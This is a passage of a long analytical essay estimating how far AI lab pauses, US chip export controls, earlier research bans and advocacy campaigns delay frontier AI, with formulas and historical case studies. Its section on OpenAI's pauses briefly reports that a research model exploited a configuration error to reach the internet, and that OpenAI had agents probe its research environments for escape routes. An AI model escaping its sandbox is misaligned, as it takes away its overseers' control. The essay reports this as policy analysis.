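| Its largest planned RL run | until 28 August | when the run was due to start |
| RL and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | how much research slowed without them |

OpenAI announced the August measures in a blog post. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold. The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed work after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model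 training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days. If OpenAI's research ran at half speed during both, the company lost 12 or 13 days of progress. If it ran at three-quarters speed, the company lost about six. The September pause probably slowed research more per day, because staff also could not use the company's best models.

The delay to the largest run is harder to estimate. OpenAI announced the hold on 18 August and, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, restarted the run ten days later. The hold may have begun well before the announcement. But a company can also put a run on hold before its planned start date, and the delay is then shorter than the hold.

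It isn't certain which model this run was for. *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, described Astra as the model the run would produce. But OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the restart. A run of that size could hardly have finished so quickly, so it was more likely meant for a later version or a different model. Without knowing which, we can't name the milestone that the hold delayed.

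#### Lasting costs

OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, but it did not say how long the delays lasted. Some of these effects continue after a pause ends. Many workloads stayed suspended in August until staff could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system that adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed for the AI use it monitors.

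Unlike a pause, a lasting increase in the compute a company needs keeps adding to the delay. Suppose everything OpenAI does needed 20% more compute. Using the formula for compute cuts and the values from the earlier worked example, progress would become about 1.14 times slower, and milestones two years away would arrive about three months late. In reality, only monitored use needs the extra compute. If that use accounts for a third of OpenAI's compute, the delay over two years is about a month, which is still longer than the two pauses put together.

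This calculation assumes that OpenAI doesn't buy extra chips to make up for the computing power used by monitoring, and that monitoring doesn't come to need less of it. Either change would shorten the delay. Altman seems to have had this kind of burden in mind when he explained what he meant by pacing. In posts reported by Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), he wrote that progress would remain fast but should be slower than it could be, since monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) are expensive.

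### Holding back a finished model

Companies have also postponed releases rather than training. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns raised by its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The model already existed, so the halt did not directly delay frontier AI development. OpenAI could still study the model and, where its safety rules allowed, use it for research.

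Holding back a release can still delay transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, since a model that customers can't use has little effect on the economy. It may also slow rivals, who can't train their own models on the unreleased model's outputs. The company loses revenue it could have spent on chips, though a few weeks of lost sales matter little if it can borrow or sell shares.

Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. He was again describing Anthropic's position relative to its competitors. If they released similar models on their original schedules, Anthropic's lead could shrink by months without any change in when frontier capabilities arrived.

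The delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the best-dated case, though one of the least important. In February 2025, when Anthropic was about to release it, the company's safety staff warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests. After almost a week, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which drew on reporting by Bloomberg. Because the release was imminent, we can be fairly confident that the tests delayed it by no more than about a week. Training runs planned months in advance could far more easily slip for other reasons.

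### From one company's schedule to the frontier

Even if Anthropic's account is accurate and its next model is exactly six weeks late, the effect on the frontier depends on what other developers would have done without the postponement and whether they changed their plans because of it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says that the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. If Google reaches the next milestone on its original schedule, and sooner than Anthropic would have without the postponement, then the postponement doesn't delay that milestone.

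Public releases don't show how capable the most advanced AI models currently are. Freedom Bunker repeats a report that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more capable than any they have sold. An outsider who used product launches to date advances in AI could be off by months.

The delay would also be hard to see in measurements of progress. METR estimates that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. At those speeds, six months of work produces between 8 and 18 months of progress at the old pace. A complete six-week halt at double speed would lose about three months of old-pace progress, much less than the 10-month width of that range. Anthropic's actual postponement, with research continuing, would be even harder to detect.

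Outside evaluators could at least settle the dispute about the company's own dates. METR's staff were inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so they were there when it disclosed the delay. If Anthropic routinely gave its evaluators dated training plans, they could later confirm when a run had been due and when it began. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment before each frontier training run, and those assessments could serve the same purpose. To estimate any delay at the frontier, a regulator would need such records from every leading developer, along with some estimate of how each responds to the others. Even complete records would only show what companies planned, and training runs often fall behind schedule.

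### The 2023 letter

The best-known request for a pause came in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the important developers. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. If the developers didn't agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

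More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no leading developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Musk started his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

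OpenAI's response shows that measuring a pause without a baseline can be misleading. In April 2023, Altman said that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. OpenAI could therefore have promised not to start training GPT-5 for six months and kept the promise without changing its plans. Observers would have recorded a six-month pause by the leading developer, although the delay might have been close to zero.

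People disagree about the letter's effect. It probably didn't affect training runs in 2023, since nobody stopped, but it could have influenced laws, public opinion or the people who later ran AI companies.

Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, considered the letter a success six months later. He hadn't expected companies to stop, and pointed instead to hearings in the US Senate and the AI safety summit that the British government was planning for November. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already given politicians plenty of reason to pay attention to AI, so both might have happened without the letter. Even if the letter did help bring about the summit, that wouldn't show that the summit delayed transformative AI.

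Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers who study the harms of existing AI systems complained that the letter added to the hype about the technology. If hype attracts money and talented people, a letter asking for a pause might bring transformative AI closer. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so a lasting 1% increase in the growth rate of compute would bring a milestone that was ten years away forward by about five weeks. A 1% change in either direction would be too small to detect in investment figures, let alone trace to one letter, so we can't use those figures to determine whether the letter delayed transformative AI or sped it up.

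Another objection is that the letter asked for a pause too early. Amodei wrote in 2026 that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone effectively or act coherently in the world. He compared studying them to learn about the dangers of advanced AI to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This objection concerns the value of a delay rather than its length. A six-month pause in 2023 might have delayed later milestones by several months and still done little for safety, except by giving governments more time to prepare.

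Amodei's explanation of his change of mind is also some evidence about the letter's influence. He says that AI's acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face convinced him to call for slower progress. His September essay links to the 2023 letter as an early proposal to slow AI, but he doesn't list it among his reasons. OpenAI attributed its August pauses to the same attack and to early signs that Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Executives may not know or admit everything that influenced them, and the letter may have made their employees and the public more willing to support a pause. But the employees' open letter of July 2026 also followed the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to say how much of the support for slowing down would have existed without the 2023 letter.

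## Restrictions that can be compared with something: chip export controls and earlier research bans

Like outsiders trying to measure a company's pause, researchers who study other kinds of policy can't observe what would have happened without the policy. They often estimate it using a comparison group, a similar group that the policy didn't affect.

Suppose that scientists in two fields each publish 100 papers a year, and the government restricts one field. Three years later, the restricted field publishes 120 papers a year and the other publishes 200. If both would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the restriction reduced the field's output by 40%. Someone who looked only at the restricted field could miss this loss, because its output still grew. Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences, because it compares the change in one group with the change in the other.

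Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, set three conditions for a comparison group:

- The restriction doesn't affect it.
- It resembled the restricted group beforehand.
- Without the restriction, the two groups would have gone on developing in the same way.

Nobody can check the last condition directly, so researchers have to argue for it. The restriction should also be unexpected, because if people see it coming, they change their behaviour early and the "before" figures no longer show what was normal.

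A worldwide AI slowdown would have no comparison group. But the US government restricts AI chip exports to one country, and governments and scientists have restricted particular fields of research in the past.

### US export controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the US government banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, which the government also banned a year later. In December 2024 the government added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. It blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 but allowed it again that summer, and in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200.

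The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers chips that never enter China. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, it requires licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators that already do this have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

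The export controls have changed direction so many times that they are not one policy with one starting date, so a before-and-after comparison has no obvious dividing line.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators usually express the gap in months. They test a Chinese model and look for the date when American developers first released an equally good model.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. At cyberattack tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

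Both CAISI estimates combine many benchmarks. A statistical model jointly estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of each AI. An AI that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so an AI that solves half of a set of tasks would solve about 91% of them if it gained 400 points.

The choice of benchmarks makes a great difference, as a few of CAISI's results show (all scores are percentages):

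| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| School mathematics competition | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Turning software flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

The three models hardly differ on the science and mathematics questions, because they all get nearly everything right. CAISI's own software test isn't public, so developers can't have trained on it. Z.ai placed its model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on this test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

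Epoch AI's estimate is similar to CAISI's. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in general capability between GLM-5.3, released in August, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

The UK government's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. CAISI gives Kimi K3's cyber score a wider margin of error than other models' scores because it comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

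A gap in scores can give a very different impression from a gap in months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's analysis of LiveBench, another set of tests. In October 2026 DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. The gap had been 15% early in the year. But on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing how quickly scores on that test have been rising.

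The measured gap also depends on the date of the test, so an advocate could pick whichever date suited their argument. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, because American companies had released better models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). If the best Chinese model is four months behind on the day it comes out, and no Chinese developer improves on it for five months, the gap grows to nine months and then shrinks again with the next release.

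### Why the gap is not the delay

To turn the gap into a delay, we need to know what it would have been without the controls. Let $G_1$ be the gap we measure and $G_0$ the gap there would have been. If the controls don't change the American dates, then

$$\text{delay to Chinese AI} = G_1 - G_0$$

Suppose Chinese developers are measured to be seven months behind American ones. If they would have been four months behind without the export controls, the controls delayed them by three months. If they would have been seven months behind anyway, the controls did not delay them. If they would have been two months ahead, the controls delayed them by nine months. The last case is the only one in which the controls also delayed the frontier, by two months, because in the other two American companies would have reached the milestone first anyway.

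CAISI's assessments measure $G_1$ but don't estimate $G_0$. The gap before October 2022 is a poor substitute for $G_0$ because ChatGPT had not yet appeared and few companies in either country were spending heavily on language models.

American developers can't serve as the comparison group either, because they had more money and experience from the start. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. These differences would leave a gap even if China could buy every chip it wanted. But the controls partly affect these differences too, since Qian also says the shortage of compute makes Chinese laboratories less attractive to researchers, who have less freedom to try out ideas there.

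The controls may also affect American developers. When chips are scarce, American buyers get some of those that Nvidia can't sell to China. If this gave a leading developer 5% more compute, and its compute was tripling every year, it would reach each level of compute about 16 days earlier than it otherwise would. Controls meant to slow China might therefore bring frontier AI forward by up to about two weeks.

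Several things make the controls look weaker than they would be by themselves:

- Chinese companies bought chips before each ban took effect, so a ban may hardly slow them until those chips are out of date.
- Smugglers bring in chips that the rules forbid, and until November 2026 companies could legally rent them abroad.
- Distillation may keep Chinese developers close to the frontier even if their own research is slow. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale.
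- China makes its own AI chips. They are much weaker, with Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT offering about a twenty-fifth of the peak low-precision computing power of Nvidia's Rubin, but the controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to improve and buy them.

A ban's effect could therefore be small at first, grow as the stockpile ages, and shrink again once domestic chips are good enough. A measurement in any one year would miss most of this change. The effect also depends on the kind of progress the controls are meant to slow. Barnett uses his catalogue of innovations to argue that the controls are unlikely to slow China's algorithmic progress much, because China already has enough hardware for the experiments that progress requires.

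#### What the companies expect

Some people inside Chinese companies have estimated how long restrictions would delay their own models. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so the next, Kimi K4, would have been due around January 2027. A person who knows the company's operations told Reuters that it could now come around the middle of 2027, about five or six months late. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, it would expect the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more.

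Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but later hoped to finish it by the end of the year. The Business Times quotes a source who blamed this delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation. The source said the new computing rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On this account, the rule might add up to about three months to the existing delay, or more if the release comes after the first quarter.

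These figures are closer to estimates of delay than the measured gaps are, because they compare a new schedule with an old one. But they have the same weakness as Anthropic's account of its postponed training run: a company that is late for other reasons might blame the American government. They also cover the release of only one model. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which uses a smaller existing model and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

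#### Comparing Chinese developers with one another

The November 2026 rule allows a better comparison than the earlier controls because it affects some Chinese companies more than others. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If Moonshot's releases fall behind in 2027 while DeepSeek's stay on schedule, that would be some evidence of the rule's effect.

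The comparison would still be weak evidence. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and if it gets chips that DeepSeek would have used, the rule affects the comparison group too. Moonshot has also been looking for computing power to rent in Europe, which may reduce the rule's effect. Each company releases a major model only about twice a year, so one training run that went wrong for unrelated reasons could look like an effect of the rule.

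The safeguards against distillation became stronger at about the same time as the computing rule. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a way to separate their effects. Developers use other models' outputs mostly in post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, while pretraining a new flagship takes a lot of compute. Updates to existing models should therefore be affected first by the safeguards, and new flagships should be affected more by the computing rule.

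### Limits on funding for stem-cell research

Furman and colleagues had a much better comparison group. They studied research on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin first isolated these cells in 1998. Isolating them destroyed embryos, which made public funding controversial. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal money for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. Researchers could still use private or state money for new lines if they kept this work physically separate from anything federally funded.

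Furman and colleagues compared stem-cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both were 1998 breakthroughs in cell biology pioneered in the United States, and scientists in 2001 thought them about equally important. The two fields require different techniques, so a stem-cell researcher who lost funding couldn't easily switch to RNA interference.

They began with 16 important papers on embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. They counted the citations each paper received every year, separating citations by American authors from those by foreign authors. The foreign citations show how research went where the American policy didn't apply. The RNA interference papers show how far the American share of a new field would have fallen anyway as science spread to other countries.

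| Period | American stem-cell research compared with what was expected |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

The shortfall was largest in 2003 and was no longer statistically significant by 2007. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only in part. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues also held up well after 2001. State governments contributed little to the early recovery because the first state grants did not come until December 2005.

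The August announcement cannot explain the decline in 2001, because a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues attribute the decline to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, when the new administration put funding applications on hold. Research can evidently slow when people expect a restriction, even before they know what it will be.

The result depends on the choice of comparison group. Furman and colleagues rejected research on adult and animal stem cells as a comparison because many laboratories worked on both these and embryonic cells, and the policy probably affected both kinds of research. When they tried this comparison, American embryonic research fell significantly short only in 2002 and 2003. This could be because the policy also hurt the comparison group, or because American stem-cell research as a whole was losing ground for some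 other reason. In the second case, the main estimate overstates the policy's effect. A comparison with papers from the same journals gave results similar to the main ones.

#### From lost papers to lost time

The study measures missing research, which can be roughly converted into a delay. If American researchers would otherwise have produced the same amount every year from 2001 to 2007, they lost about 2.9 years' worth of work out of seven. American and foreign researchers published about the same number of papers before the policy, so the world lost perhaps 1.4 years' worth. It would then have reached the level of knowledge otherwise expected in 2007 about 1.4 years late.

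The true figure for the world could well be lower. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support for the field, and if American restrictions encouraged those increases, foreign researchers made up some of the loss. In 2007, Shinya Yamanaka's group in Japan and Thomson's in Wisconsin also turned ordinary human cells into cells much like embryonic ones, without using embryos. A milestone defined as "a treatment made from such cells" may therefore have been delayed by much less than 1.4 years.

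The restriction took away one source of a resource that well-connected researchers could get elsewhere, much as Moonshot can look for chips in Europe. The recovery took several years, which is short compared with the time it takes to develop a medical treatment. But on some of the forecasts described earlier, AI could automate its own research within two years, so a similar recovery by Chinese developers might come too late to matter.

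### Recombinant DNA and nuclear fission

Other restrictions have no good comparison group, and historians have to judge how much delay they caused.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Their worries included bacteria that carried new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. Scientists largely complied. At a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, they agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded.

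Judging by the dates, the direct delay was at most seven months for experiments that resumed after the conference, and just under two years for those that waited for the rules. The delay was shorter wherever nobody had been ready to do the experiment. Laboratories in other countries don't provide a comparison, since they observed the moratorium too.

The rules that followed may have mattered more than the moratorium. In 1978 several teams were competing to make bacteria produce human insulin. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to use the natural human gene, which American rules allowed only in a laboratory of the highest security. The group had to work at a British military site, where contamination ruined the experiment. A rival team, from the company Genentech and the City of Hope research centre, avoided the requirement by building the gene chemically, and announced its success that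 September. The rules slowed Gilbert's team, but they probably did not delay human insulin, which reached American patients a few years later.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, tried to delay a rival country rather than a whole field. After chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission, he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and in early 1939 he urged physicists to stop publishing research on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway, and Szilard then published his own. From 1940, however, American journals held back papers that might help Germany. Katja Grace's 2015 case study, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, examines his efforts as an early attempt to reduce the risk from a future technology.

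The case for a substantial delay rests mainly on one unpublished American measurement, which showed that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that wasn't pure enough and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. If the Americans had published their measurement, the Germans might have noticed Bothe's mistake. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities were to blame, and the army seems to have decided that pure enough graphite would cost too much. If so, publication would have changed little.

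Secrecy also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. An AI company that suddenly stopped publishing one line of research might alert its rivals in the same way.

Germany never built a bomb, so there is no date from which to calculate the delay. Even if secrecy set the German reactor project back a year, the army had concluded by 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war and gave the work low priority.

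### Whether someone else would have invented it anyway

If several people are close to the same invention, stopping one of them hardly delays it. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that inventions become almost inevitable once the knowledge and tools they depend on exist.

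Robert Merton went further in 1961. He argued that several people normally make the same discovery, and that many discoveries with only one discoverer would have had more if the others hadn't given up when they read that someone had already made the discovery.

If the second discoverer worked independently, the time between the two discoveries is a rough estimate of how long losing the first discoverer would have delayed things. Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 of these cases. The discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of them, and ten or more years apart in about a third. So losing the first inventor could sometimes have caused a decade's delay, even for inventions made more than once. The sample leaves out discoveries that only one person ever made, which might have been delayed even longer.

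The AI company Mechanize applied this kind of argument to AI in its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*. It argues that technologies appear once their prerequisites are in place, whatever anyone wants, and cites simultaneous inventions and civilisations that developed similar technologies without contact with each other. It believes that AI that can do all human work is coming, and that people can choose only whether to hasten it or wait for others to start. Mechanize sells tools for training AI to do jobs, so it would benefit if people accepted this argument.

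One company is unlikely to be able to delay AI by much, because its rivals use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers. If any one of the leading companies had never existed, the others would probably have reached today's capabilities only slightly later.

The argument from simultaneous invention is much weaker against restrictions that apply to everyone. The race between Bell and Gray shows what would have happened without Bell. But both men had access to batteries, wire and the published science of electricity, so we can't infer from their race how long the telephone would have been delayed if nobody had been able to buy wire. Under Ogburn and Thomas's own theory, removing a prerequisite should delay every inventor at once, as a worldwide limit on AI chips would.

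Also, even if AI that can do all human work is inevitable, it could still be delayed, for example from 2035 to 2060. If people can hasten its arrival, as Mechanize says, then the date isn't fixed.

### Technologies held back for decades

Nuclear power is the usual example of a long delay. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but they have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. No reactor whose construction began between 1979 and 2012 has supplied power to the American grid. The first of a new generation, at Vogtle in Georgia, started up in 2023.

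It isn't clear how much of this was due to regulation. Stricter safety rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build. But demand for electricity also grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than forecast, and utilities were already cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. France, which gets around two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, shows that a rich country could have built far more. But it fails the second condition for a comparison group, because it had little coal or gas of its own and a state-owned utility that repeatedly built the same design.

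Other technologies seem to have been held back. Public opposition has stopped even small experiments in cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Researchers rarely test vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, although this can be much faster than waiting for people to catch a disease. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but many more could build them. People who compile such examples look for successful restrictions, just as Ogburn and Thomas looked for duplicate inventions, so the examples don't show how often restrictions work.

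AI may be harder to hold back than nuclear power. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead, so they lost fairly little. If AI can do most human work, there may be no comparable substitute, and a country that gave it up would fall behind economically and perhaps militarily. Anyone who steals a finished model can also copy it in hours, which isn't true of a power station.

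AI is easier to restrict in another respect. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and training a frontier model takes a very large number of those chips in data centres that are hard to hide. Cutting-edge research also tends to be concentrated in a few places, and it doesn't always move elsewhere when regulation drives it out. For example, China's small experimental molten-salt reactor follows a design that American engineers tested from 1965 to 1969 and then abandoned. No other country developed it further for decades, though weak commercial interest may explain this just as well as regulation does.

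Most of the nuclear delay came after the technology worked. Commercial reactors were running in the 1950s, but their spread through the economy came late or not at all. Nuclear power is therefore better evidence that regulation could postpone transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, which depends on widespread use, than that it could postpone the first system able to automate AI research. A developer could use that system internally without any outside customers, so regulation could not block it the way it blocked reactors unless a law applied inside the company.

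## Expert judgement and estimates for campaigns

A restriction causes no delay unless it is adopted. Donors to a campaign for slower AI therefore need to estimate how long the delay would be, how much the campaign changes the chance that the restriction comes into force, and how much of that change would have happened without their money.

### Attributing a delay to a campaign or a donor

These estimates combine by multiplication:

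$$\text{expected delay} = \Delta p \times D \times s$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the campaign's effect on the probability of the policy, and $D$ is the delay if the policy comes into force. The last factor, $s$, is the share of the campaign's effect that would be missing without the particular donor, grant or employee.

Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a law from 10% to 11%, and the law would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by four months. The campaign's expected delay is 1% of four months, or about 1.2 days. This is an average over a 99% chance that the campaign makes no difference and a 1% chance that it causes the full four-month delay. If a single donor paid for the campaign, and there was an even chance that someone else would have paid instead, the donor is responsible for half of the expected delay, or about 0.6 days.

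The delay $D$ excludes any time developers would have taken anyway, which could be substantial. In an earlier discussion of AI risk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected concern about safety to slow developers by three to six months if the dangers looked significant but subtle.

The shares of different contributors don't have to add up to 100%. If a law caused a four-month delay and would have failed if any one of three groups had not worked on it, each group can truthfully claim all four months. A donor deciding whether to support one of the groups can use that group's full figure, but anyone who adds up the three claims will count the same four months three times.

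Small uncertainties in the factors become a large uncertainty in the result. In this invented example, each factor has a tenfold range:

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the law's probability | 0.3 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| Delay if the law passes | 1.2 months | 12 months |
| Donor's share | 10% | 100% |
| Expected delay due to the donor | 16 minutes | 11 days |

The result has a thousandfold range, but the three factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and about equally likely in either direction on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product is about 54-fold, from an hour to two and a half days. The errors may not be independent, though, because a stricter law would cause a longer delay but be harder to pass.

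### What a campaign would have to achieve

PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organisations that campaign to halt frontier AI development. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI says funding its work is one of the best-value ways to reduce the risk from AI, because a social movement could make efforts to govern AI much more likely to succeed. This is a claim about $\Delta p$ in the formula.

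We can instead work out the smallest delay that would justify a campaign's cost. PauseAI US put its salaries at $260,000 a year in *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, a question-and-answer post with its founder, Holly Elmore. Events and running costs brought the total to nearly $300,000.

*How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* puts the value at roughly half a billion dollars. It starts from charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that $300 million of extra donations would save about 30,000 lives, or roughly $0.50 per day of life. If AGI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, delaying it by a day gives the world's population, rounded up to ten billion, an expected one billion extra days of life.

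At that price, PauseAI US would justify a year's budget by delaying AGI by 52 seconds, or by having a one-in-200,000 chance of delaying it by four months. Even the pessimistic estimate in the invented example, 16 minutes, is far longer than 52 seconds.

A commenter on the half-billion-dollar estimate objected that $0.50 is the cost of buying a day of life through the cheapest health charities, not what the day is worth. People in rich countries pay thousands of dollars for a day of life. The commenter also doubted that any existing project could turn $500 million into a day's delay. But a fairly small organisation doesn't need to spend that much to pass the 52-second test. The result depends much more on whether its work delays AGI at all, since a campaign that brings a dangerous AGI closer isn't worth funding at any budget.

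### How far one researcher or product sped AI up

The same reasoning applies to people who may have sped up AI development. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. He did so to make AI safer, but critics say RLHF also made it more useful and profitable. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defended the work and discussed how much it had accelerated AI.

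In a footnote he added later, he made the "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He also guessed that he was among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most in that period, but not the top ten.

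Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. He argued that RLHF was the main thing separating ChatGPT from the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and added about $10 billion to investment in AI. He put total investment at $200–500 billion, so this was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano's estimates in reply were for the effect on AGI:

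| Event | How much earlier AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| Investment 2–5% higher in a single year | less than a week |
| Total investment 2–5% higher | 1–2 weeks |
| Release of ChatGPT | probably 1–4 weeks |

A simple calculation gives similar figures. If investment doubled every year and nothing else affected progress, a 2–5% increase would bring each level of investment forward by 10 to 26 days. Christiano's range of one to two weeks is lower, and he said the answer would depend on factors such as diminishing returns and the importance of skilled people. Habryka guessed that the $10 billion would speed up AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment, because much of it would go directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's range by that factor would give three to ten weeks.

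They also disagreed about how much a single event could have affected investment. Christiano objected that if ChatGPT had such a large effect, then so did the invention of the Transformer, Microsoft's decision to invest in OpenAI and many other events, and together they would explain far more than all the variation in investment. A participant in the discussion pointed out that only variances add up in this way, not effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each have raised or lowered it by $10 billion. Many events can therefore be as important as Habryka thought ChatGPT was.

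Christiano's strongest reason for a low estimate was that other people would have developed RLHF eventually, which makes $s$ small. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that work of this kind does more harm than the argument suggests. The argument is risky to apply as a general rule. If ten researchers each assume that the other nine would do the work anyway, each counts almost no acceleration from their own work, although together they cause all of it.

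### Restrictions that last for years

Raising the chance of a four-month delay by one percentage point adds 1.2 days to the expected delay, while raising the chance of a ten-year delay by the same amount adds more than five weeks. The largest part of a campaign's expected effect may therefore come from an outcome that few of its supporters are asking for.

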